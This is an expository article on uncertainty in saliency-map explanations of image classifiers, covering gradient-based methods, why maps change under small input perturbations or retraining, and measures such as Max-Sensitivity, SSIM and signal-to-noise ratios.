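# Uncertainty in saliency-map explanations of image classifiers

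## Saliency maps and what it means for one to be uncertain

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "husky" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose millions of numerical weights come out of training on labelled examples, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly off those weights. A saliency map is an attempt to supply a reason after the fact. It is an image-sized array of scores, one for each pixel or region, and each score stands for how much that part of the picture mattered to the classifier's output for that image. Most people meet it as a heatmap laid over a photograph. (Vision scientists use the same term for a map of where human eyes go first, which is a different thing.)

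The bright areas in an image's saliency map can move if someone adds noise too faint to see, retrains the network from different random starting weights, or changes a setting in the software that draws the map. Explanation uncertainty is the spread of the maps produced for a single image by sampling a stated source of variation such as these. The source must be stated because a map that barely changes under input noise may change a great deal after retraining, and readers can't tell from a bare "± 0.1" which source was sampled.

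### Class scores and gradients

For an image $x$, the classifier computes a number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, the class score (or logit), and predicts the class with the highest one. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The gradient of a class score with respect to the image is the list of the score's partial derivatives, one per pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the score rises when that value increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient takes little computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, and a single backward pass carried to the input gives all the derivatives at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

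Most maps differentiate the score and not the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the reason while generating artificial images typical of a class: one can raise a class's probability simply by pushing the other scores down. The derivative of the probability has the same mixture in it:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

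The expression includes every class's gradient, and the bracket is nearly zero when $p_c$ is close to one. The gradient of a single score also has a weakness, because adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient without changing the probabilities or the training loss. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, take this point from Srinivas and Fleuret and use it to argue against relying on the gradient of one score alone. The gradient of the difference between two scores stays the same because the added function cancels.

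### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one filter over all positions form a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, so that edges combine into textures and textures into parts of objects. The grids shrink through either pooling, which keeps, for example, the largest value in each small window, or filters that move two positions at a time. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found in *Striving for Simplicity* that these larger steps can replace pooling without loss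 of accuracy on several benchmarks. Each unit in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image but still corresponds to a rough location in it. In VGG-16, a much-studied CNN from 2014, the last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 14 by 14 positions.

The vision transformer (ViT, 2020) cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also uses a class token, which has a learned initial value and doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. Attention then mixes the tokens according to how well queries match keys, using the formula $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values and $d$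 is the length of a key. A small network then transforms each token separately. After the last layer, a linear function of the class token gives the class scores (some versions average the patch tokens instead). Information from one corner of the image can reach the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas in a CNN it has to pass through many layers.

### The basic maps

The saliency maps in common use date from 2013 to 2018, so they all predate the vision transformer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, still covers every one of them.

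The plain gradient is the oldest, and the others modify it:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues used a linear model to justify treating the gradient as a saliency map. If the score were $w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would show the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but its score is roughly linear close to a given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that approximation. For colour images, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three channels to get one value per pixel.

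A derivative describes a function only near one point, so it can be badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1, a problem usually called saturation.

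Input×Gradient, from 2016, multiplies each derivative by the pixel value, $x \odot \partial S_c/\partial x$. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. The maps also look sharper, partly because the product retains the photograph's own edges. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the software encodes black as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. If the network was trained on images with the average subtracted, as is common, the map can't highlight pixels of the average colour instead.

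Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the one-input network with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient along the line is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. However, the black ball's pixels still score 0 against a black baseline.

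SmoothGrad, also from 2017, starts from a different complaint, namely that gradient maps look like static. It averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that little changed beyond 50 copies. The choice between averaging signed and absolute derivatives changes what the map represents. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average estimates the true gradient of a blurred version of the score function, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any such blurred model.

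VarGrad keeps the noisy copies and takes their variance at each pixel in place of the mean. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes it as

$$\tilde M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)^2 - \hat M_c(x)^2$$

VarGrad was introduced as a saliency map, but the same calculation also measures explanation uncertainty under input noise. For a smooth score function and small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its value at pixel $i$ is approximately $\sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A pixel with a large but constant gradient therefore has a VarGrad of zero, so high importance does not imply high variance.

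The remaining two maps grew up with CNNs. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU unit lets the gradient through only if its input was positive. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, adds the condition that the incoming gradient be positive too. With $f^l$ for the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ for the signal arriving from the layer above,

$$R^l = \mathbf 1[f^l>0]\;\mathbf 1[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

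The result is crisp, and it is not a true gradient, as its inventors acknowledged.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer and not at the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight, then add up the weighted feature maps and discard negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

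Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. For VGG-16 the grid is 14 by 14, and stretching it to the size of the photograph produces the smooth blobs seen in published figures.

### Five properties that people confuse

Stability is how little a map changes under small changes to the input. Smilkov and colleagues took one image, drew a single sample of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and added it in small steps. A person cannot tell the clean image from the final noisy one, and the network classified every version correctly. But the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, even as a fraction of the largest derivative in the map. Ordinary training does not force derivatives to vary smoothly.

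Explanation uncertainty includes more than stability under input changes. Suppose five copies of a network, trained from different starting weights, all classify a photograph as "husky". A point on the dog's muzzle scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 in their five maps, and a patch of snow scores 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The standard deviations are about 0.06 for the muzzle and 0.37 for the snow. Even if none of the five maps changed under input noise, the role of the snow would still be unclear.

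Faithfulness is the degree to which a map marks what the model used. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to separate doctors from nurses and found that its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Their training pictures came from an image search in which 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. This is consistent with the maps having correctly exposed a reliance on gender, but rebalancing the data might well have improved accuracy whatever the maps showed. A more direct test is to cover patches of the image, measure how the classifier's score changes, and compare the resulting occlusion map with the saliency map. Across 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254, which is not high but is above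 the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

Localisation, the degree to which a map falls on the labelled object, differs from how well the map explains the classifier's output. The Grad-CAM paper contains an image of a dog and a cat, altered imperceptibly so that VGG-16 gives "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fall accurately on the two animals. The paper counts this as robustness. It is good localisation, but outlining the boxer does not explain why the network's output was "airliner". Conversely, Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks pixels on the leaf. A localisation test would penalise the map for marking the leaf, even if the classifier did use it.

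Predictive uncertainty is about the class, not the map. Before the alteration, VGG-16 assigned "boxer" a probability of only 0.40 for the dog-and-cat picture. Afterwards it assigned a wrong class a probability close to 1, which shows that the softmax probability is only a rough gauge of predictive uncertainty. Neither probability measures the spread of the map.

### An uncertain explanation and an explanation of uncertainty

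A heatmap titled "uncertainty" can show either of two unrelated things: where the saliency scores vary between sampled maps, or which pixels increase the model's uncertainty about the class.

Jeong and colleagues build the latter kind. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and they calculate vacuity, the lack of evidence, as $u = K/(K+\sum_k e_k)$. With ten classes and no evidence, vacuity is 1. With 90 units of evidence for "husky" and none for any other class, it falls to 0.1. If the 90 units are split equally between "husky" and "wolf", vacuity is still 0.1, but the evidence now conflicts, which a second quantity, dissonance, measures. A gradient method then traces both quantities back to regions of the image, producing one map of missing evidence and another of conflicting evidence.

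The same paper describes earlier work on explanation uncertainty by Chakraborty and colleagues, who computed mean and variance saliency maps across an ensemble of Bayesian networks, which carry probability distributions over their weights. High variance marks a region whose importance differs between plausible models, but that region does not necessarily make any of them uncertain. A vacuity map is also a saliency map, but its target is the model's uncertainty instead of a class, so it has its own explanation uncertainty that would have to be measured separately.

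### What can vary

To get a spread of saliency maps, one has to sample at least one of the input, the classifier's weights, the contrast class and the method's settings.

Sampling the input means adding noise or making other changes too small to alter what the picture shows. Sampling the weights means comparing networks that training could equally well have produced, either by training several times (a deep ensemble) or by randomly switching off units at prediction time (Monte Carlo dropout).

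The contrast class is easier to overlook. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the questions "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and the broader "Why dog?". Fur texture may distinguish two breeds but be useless for telling a dog from a cat. For a gradient map, answering the contrastive question means differentiating $S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{shih-tzu}}$ instead of $S_{\text{husky}}$, and each alternative breed gives another map.

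Settings differ by method, and so does the price of drawing one map.

| Map | Year | Backward passes | Settings that change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2013 | 1 | signed or absolute values; merging of colour channels |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2014 | 1 | signed or absolute values; merging of colour channels |
| Input×Gradient | 2016 | 1 | which colour the software encodes as zero |
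| Grad-CAM | 2016 | 1 | layer; method of enlargement |
| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | about 20 to 300 | baseline; path; number of steps |
| SmoothGrad | 2017 | $n$ | $\sigma$; $n$; signed or absolute values |
| VarGrad | 2018 | $n$ | $\sigma$; $n$ |

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much a setting can matter. The output is the smaller of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight path, gives all the credit to $x_1$. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each of them half. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective. The differences are large on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median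 rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

These spreads should not be pooled. Variation across retrained networks reflects ignorance about which model the data support. Variation across contrast classes comes mostly from asking different questions, and no amount of data would eliminate it. Variation across baselines falls between these. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. That seems right, but the disagreement still shows users that a conclusion depends on a setting nobody had a strong reason to pick.

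### Two measures of change

Max-Sensitivity puts a number on instability. It comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), and it is the largest change in the map that any perturbation $\delta$ within a radius $r$ can produce. The original takes the change in absolute terms. The relative form divides by the size of the unperturbed map, so that multiplying every score by ten makes no difference:

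$$\text{MaxSens}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|}{\|M(x)\|}$$

A Max-Sensitivity of 0.5 means that some perturbation changed the map by half its own size, and lower values mean a more stable map. In practice, one draws random perturbations and keeps the largest change. This can only underestimate the true maximum, so the value means little without the radius and the number of draws. The relative form also becomes very large when the original map is close to zero everywhere, which can happen when gradients saturate. A low value is not a goal in itself, because a map that gives every image the same scores has a Max-Sensitivity of zero. The 2019 paper warns of drift towards this kind of uninformative constant explanation.

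The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps, whatever made them differ. It comes from research on image quality. For a small window in the same place in maps $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{C_1+2\mu_a\mu_b}{C_1+\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{ab}}{C_2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance inside the window, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, with 1 for identical maps. Since the constants depend on the range of values, both maps need the same scale first. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, who used SSIM alongside rank correlation, rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1, a step that also erases any difference in overall strength. Two blank windows count as a perfect match,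 so a pair of mostly empty maps can score high even when their few bright spots are in different places.

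## Why gradient maps change when the image barely does

Ordinary training does not force derivatives to vary smoothly, so a score can stay level while its gradient changes direction sharply. This is due partly to the shape of the functions that networks compute, partly to the strides of their layers, and partly to the random initial weights.

### Kinks in the score

Two pixels are enough to show how a gradient map can reverse while the score stays the same. Let the score be $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At (0.50, 0.49), the score is 0.50 and only the first pixel affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). If the first pixel darkens by 0.01 and the second brightens by the same amount, the input becomes (0.49, 0.50). The score is still 0.50, but the gradient is now (0, 1).

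By the relative measure used in Max-Sensitivity, the map changed by $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ times its own size. The gradient flips at the line $x_1=x_2$, about 0.007 from the starting point. Perturbations shorter than that leave the map unchanged, so Max-Sensitivity at this point is 0 for a radius just below 0.007 and 1.41 for a radius just above it.

Neural networks contain many such kinks. A single ReLU unit can create one, since $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. So can a single max-pooling window, which passes the whole gradient to the position with the largest value. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off, and each pooling window selects one position. As long as that pattern holds, the score of a CNN built from these parts is an exactly linear function of the pixels, so its gradient is constant. When a small change to the image switches a unit, the gradient jumps. Smilkov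 and colleagues suggested this discontinuity in the derivative as an explanation for the fluctuations they had plotted for a single pixel.

Both maps in the example are correct. Each gives the network's sensitivity at its own input, and the maps differ because that sensitivity differs between the two inputs. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) make this point about saliency maps in general in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. It would still be a mistake to read (1, 0) as meaning that the second pixel doesn't matter. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives roughly (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second. These averages are a better guide to the function, which depends on both pixels.

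It is still unclear whether the speckle in real maps has the same harmless origin. Smilkov and colleagues (2017) conjectured that it does, but allowed that pixels scattered across a picture might really be central to the decision. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues proposed instead that irrelevant features get through the ReLU units, and tried to suppress them by applying a threshold at each layer during the backward pass. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still leaves open whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

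### Shattered gradients in deep networks

Depth makes the jumps more frequent. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built toy networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input didn't help predict the derivative at the next, 0.016 away.

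Counting paths through the network explains why the gradient changes. The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit on it is switched on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that any image switches on half the units in each layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both of two images. A unit that is on for the first image is then on for the second with probability ½. A path through $L$ layers that is on for the first image is therefore still on for the second with probability $1/2^L$, which is also the correlation between the two gradients. For ten layers, it is about 0.001.

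Residual networks, or ResNets, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These slow the decay because many routes through the network bypass most of the units. Skip connections alone only change the correlation to $(3/4)^L$. The correlation falls more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$, when they are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and variance, and with a factor $\beta$ that shrinks what each layer adds. For a 100-layer ResNet, the theoretical correlation is 0.7 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta=1$. In tests on convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, using small photographs from CIFAR-10, the similarities between different images' gradients disappeared with depth in the plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in the ResNets.

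These figures don't apply to a trained classifier. The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The theorem also compares two unrelated images, whereas explanation uncertainty under input noise concerns an image and its near-copy, which share far more than a quarter of their active units. The direction of the effect does carry over, so more layers still mean more switching and skip connections still help. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) name shattering as a reason gradient-based maps, including Grad-CAM, can be inconsistent.

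### Curvature

Kinks can also be described geometrically, which leads to a bound on how far a map can change. The images to which the network gives the same score form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If the gradient turns a long way over a short distance along the surface, the surface must bend sharply there. For the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the points with score 0.50 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and the gradient turns through 90 degrees at the corner.

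Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this picture into a theorem. They replace each ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the ResNets) gives a function very close to the ReLU, and a small one rounds the kink off. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, and with $h$ as the gradient scaled to length one, they prove that

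$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum size, because a zero gradient has no direction.

In the two-pixel example, a smaller $\beta$ makes the gradient change less between the two points. The maximum can be written as $x_2+\text{softplus}_\beta(x_1-x_2)$. With $\beta=1000$, the gradients at the two points are (1, 0) and (0, 1) to within 0.0001. With $\beta=10$, they are (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), and the output is again the same at both points.

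The bound permits large changes in two situations. First, the path along the surface may be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look identical can be far apart when measured along the surface. Second, as $\beta$ grows and the activation approaches a true ReLU, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an unmodified ReLU network. The bound gives only the maximum change, and random noise will usually change a map by much less.

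It does suggest drawing the map with softplus units at a $\beta$ of about 1 as a remedy. This takes one backward pass, compared with the 10 to 50 that Dombrowski and colleagues quote for SmoothGrad. They prove that the two remedies agree exactly for a single-layer network when SmoothGrad's noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the maps look alike. The softplus map, like SmoothGrad's signed average, is the gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier.

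Ghorbani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through second derivatives. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, with $H$ the same matrix of second derivatives as in the VarGrad approximation. (Inside one linear region of a ReLU network $H$ is zero, so the formula makes sense only for a smoothed version.) If the score is a curved function $g$ of a weighted sum, $g(w^\top x)$, every entry of the map changes by the same fraction:

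$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Suppose $w$ has length one and spreads its weight evenly over 150,528 pixel values, and the perturbation shifts each value up or down by $\varepsilon$. If the signs of the shifts are random, $w^\top\delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$ in size. If every shift matches the sign of its weight, $w^\top\delta$ is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\varepsilon$, which is about 388 times as large. This worst case grows with image size, but random draws are unlikely to come close to it, so a Max-Sensitivity estimated by sampling can fall far short of the true maximum.

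Random noise alone can change which pixels a gradient map ranks highest. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small CNN classified correctly and randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale of 255. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. This held for plain gradients, for Integrated Gradients and for DeepLIFT, a method that scores pixels by comparing each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image. The maps had not become random, since chance alone would give an overlap of 2 per cent in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Their overall shape barely moved and the changes were in local pockets, so the heatmaps look much the same at a glance even though their lists of top pixels differ.

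Perturbations designed to alter the maps changed them much more, without changing the predicted class. In a separate test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation direction that most altered the map was largely unrelated to the one that most altered the prediction, so a stable prediction is not evidence that the map is stable.

### Grid noise from strides and pooling

Some of the roughness in a map comes from the spacing of the filters and would be there even if the score were perfectly smooth. When a filter moves two positions at a time, different pixels are multiplied by different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Smooth Deep Saliency* with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At a stride of two, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every four and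 1 at the others. The map therefore shows a regular grid even though the image is uniform. At a stride of one, each pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by all four weights in turn and have a gradient of 2. Max pooling has a similar but less regular effect, because the gradient for each window goes only to the position with the largest value, and noise can change which position that is.

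Adding noise to an image does not move the grid pattern that strided layers produce in a gradient map. The grid makes each map rough but doesn't necessarily make the maps differ more from one another, so an estimate of explanation uncertainty based on input noise can miss it. Shifting the image by one pixel would reveal the grid, because every detail would then fall under different weights.

Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the grid from maps computed at hidden layers, where the pattern is strongest. First, they built a surrogate network that replaces each strided filter with two stride-one filters and a bilinear downsampling step, and trained only these new parts to reproduce the original layer's output. Second, they used a "backward hook", which averages four slightly shifted copies of the gradient at each strided layer and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Third,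 they used a "forward hook", which runs each strided layer on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, but this changes the predictions.

They rescaled each map, then measured its roughness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores. They measured faithfulness by insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the class probability, so a higher result is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so a lower result is better.

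| Change to the network | Fall in total variation (gradient maps) | Accuracy of ResNet-34 | Insertion score (DeepLIFT maps) | Deletion score (DeepLIFT maps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.29% | – | – |
| Trained surrogate | 12.6% | 73.12% | 2.1% higher | 11.8% higher (worse) |
| Backward hook | 19.5% | 73.29% | 0.8% higher | 16.2% higher (worse) |
| Forward hook | 21.8% | 53.25% | 7.0% lower (worse) | 44.2% higher (worse) |

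The reductions are averages over four networks. The largest for any one network was 28.7 per cent, on a ResNet-18 trained to detect tumours, so most of the total variation remained in every case, though some of it is presumably real structure worth keeping. Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the backward hook first because it needs no training.

The deletion scores suggest that the grid may not be purely an artefact. Herdt and colleagues suspect that a network with strided filters relies on some pixels more than on their neighbours, so a map with evenly spread scores describes the network less well. If they are right, the grid partly reflects how the network works but gives no useful information about the picture.

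### Retraining and the random starting weights

The changes described so far occur within one trained network, but a second network with the same architecture and training data, and almost the same accuracy, can also produce a quite different map of the same photograph.

A linear model with two pixels shows how starting weights can still affect a model after training. Suppose the two pixels have equal values in every training image and the correct score is that value, so the weights need to add up to 1. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so any difference between them at the start remains at the end. Starting weights of (0.3, −0.1) become (0.7, 0.3), and starting weights of (−0.2, 0.4) become (0.2, 0.8). The two models give the same score to every image of the kind they trained on, but they differ in which pixel they weight more heavily. This is epistemic uncertainty,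 because the training data cannot determine which pixel matters more.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how large the effect is in real CNNs. They trained 30 copies of each network from different random weights. Their main example was ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, where all the copies had accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For every validation image they computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 30 maps at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

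$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

For the plain gradient of ResNet-18, the average ratio was 0.59, meaning the part that varies between copies was about 70 per cent larger than the part they share. Thirty maps of pure noise would still have a ratio of about 0.18, because averaging them doesn't cancel the noise completely, so ratios below about 0.3 indicate very little shared signal.

The table gives the average ratios on Imagenette, including those for two methods not yet described, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the score among the pixels according to each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of pixels. LIME hides random regions of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

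| Map | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to Integrated Gradients) | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

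Only Grad-CAM exceeds 1. SmoothGrad averages out fluctuations around one image in one network, which doesn't reduce the differences between networks. Its maps look clean, but by these figures they are no more reproducible than those of Integrated Gradients alone.

The starting weights are only part of the cause, because training also involves other random choices, mainly the order in which the network sees the images. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-18 the same starting weights, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830 (the baseline differs from the table's because this was a separate set of networks). Converting these ratios to variances suggests that fixing the starting weights removed about 30 per cent of the noise relative to the signal, and that the other random choices accounted for the rest. The calculation is rough because it squares averages over many images, but it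 means that publishing only the random seed for the starting weights won't make a map reproducible.

They ruled out some other explanations. A slower and more conventional training schedule gave a ratio of 0.79, still well below 1, and a different form of normalisation changed almost nothing. In VGG-19, softplus units gave qualitatively similar results to ReLU units. So smoothing the kinks in ReLU, which makes a map more stable under input noise, does not make it reproducible across training runs.

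To see which features of a network matter, they trained 20 copies of each of many small CNNs, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters, on pictures of clothing. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters and fell with each extra layer. The largest drop came from adding ReLU units or max pooling. These experiments don't show whether training ends up in truly different solutions or merely amplifies small numerical differences.

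How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Someone auditing one deployed classifier wants to know what that classifier uses, and its map isn't wrong just because 29 other classifiers were possible. Woerl and colleagues were thinking of researchers who train a network on, say, tissue samples to learn which visible features go with a good prognosis. For those researchers, a region highlighted in one copy's map but not in the next is weak evidence about the disease. Looking through the maps, Woerl and colleagues had the impression that the copies partly rely on different features of the same object, in which case each map would be incomplete rather than false.

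### Where the instability gathers

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found that averaging over noise improved maps most where a uniform colour surrounded the object. This suggests that the raw gradient fluctuates most in flat backgrounds, although they judged the maps by eye and left the reason as an open question. The pattern also depends on the network. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a similar method that uses no gradients, on microscope images of blood cells infected with malaria. The two methods disagreed mainly around the parasite's outer edge in one CNN, EfficientNet-B0, and mainly inside the parasite in ResNet-18.

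Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the boundary between two classes is made up of many nearly flat pieces, and that an image close to a join between pieces has an especially fragile map because a small change moves it to where the gradient points in a different direction. They support this with a diagram, not measurements. They did measure the effect of image size, and found that maps were more robust for the small CIFAR-10 images than for the ImageNet photographs, as the argument from dimension predicts.

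There is better evidence on the effect of image corruption. Kanamugire and Djoumessi trained three CNNs and a vision transformer on 27,560 images of single blood cells. They corrupted 100 correctly classified test images with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) and blur. For the CNNs, they computed the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps of each clean image and its corrupted version. They left out the transformer because the saliency methods were designed for CNNs. The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption, then fell roughly in step with the classifier's confidence as the corruption grew. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, the bright region stayed in place but became fainter and wider, and at 0.5 it had moved. Blur changed the maps much less than noise did, presumably because it preserves the coarse shapes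 that Grad-CAM responds to.

Low confidence is not always a dependable warning that a map is unreliable. Kanamugire and Djoumessi propose it as a trigger for human review, but their own figures show that confidence can rise as accuracy falls. When they raised the Gaussian noise from 0.35 to 0.5, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 59 to 51 per cent, close to guessing between two classes, while its mean confidence rose slightly from 0.678 to 0.687. The transformer's accuracy fell from 78 to 57 per cent as its confidence rose from 0.779 to 0.826. Noise that strong also makes an image unlike anything in the training set, so the experiment can't separate the direct effect of noise on the gradient from the effect of unfamiliarity.

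Confidence is even less useful as a guide to variation across retrained networks. Woerl and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio differed between classes but did not correlate with the quality of the prediction. This doesn't contradict the malaria result, because the malaria study varied the input, while Woerl and colleagues varied the weights. A confident prediction on a clean image therefore gives some reassurance about the effect of input noise, but none about the effect of retraining.

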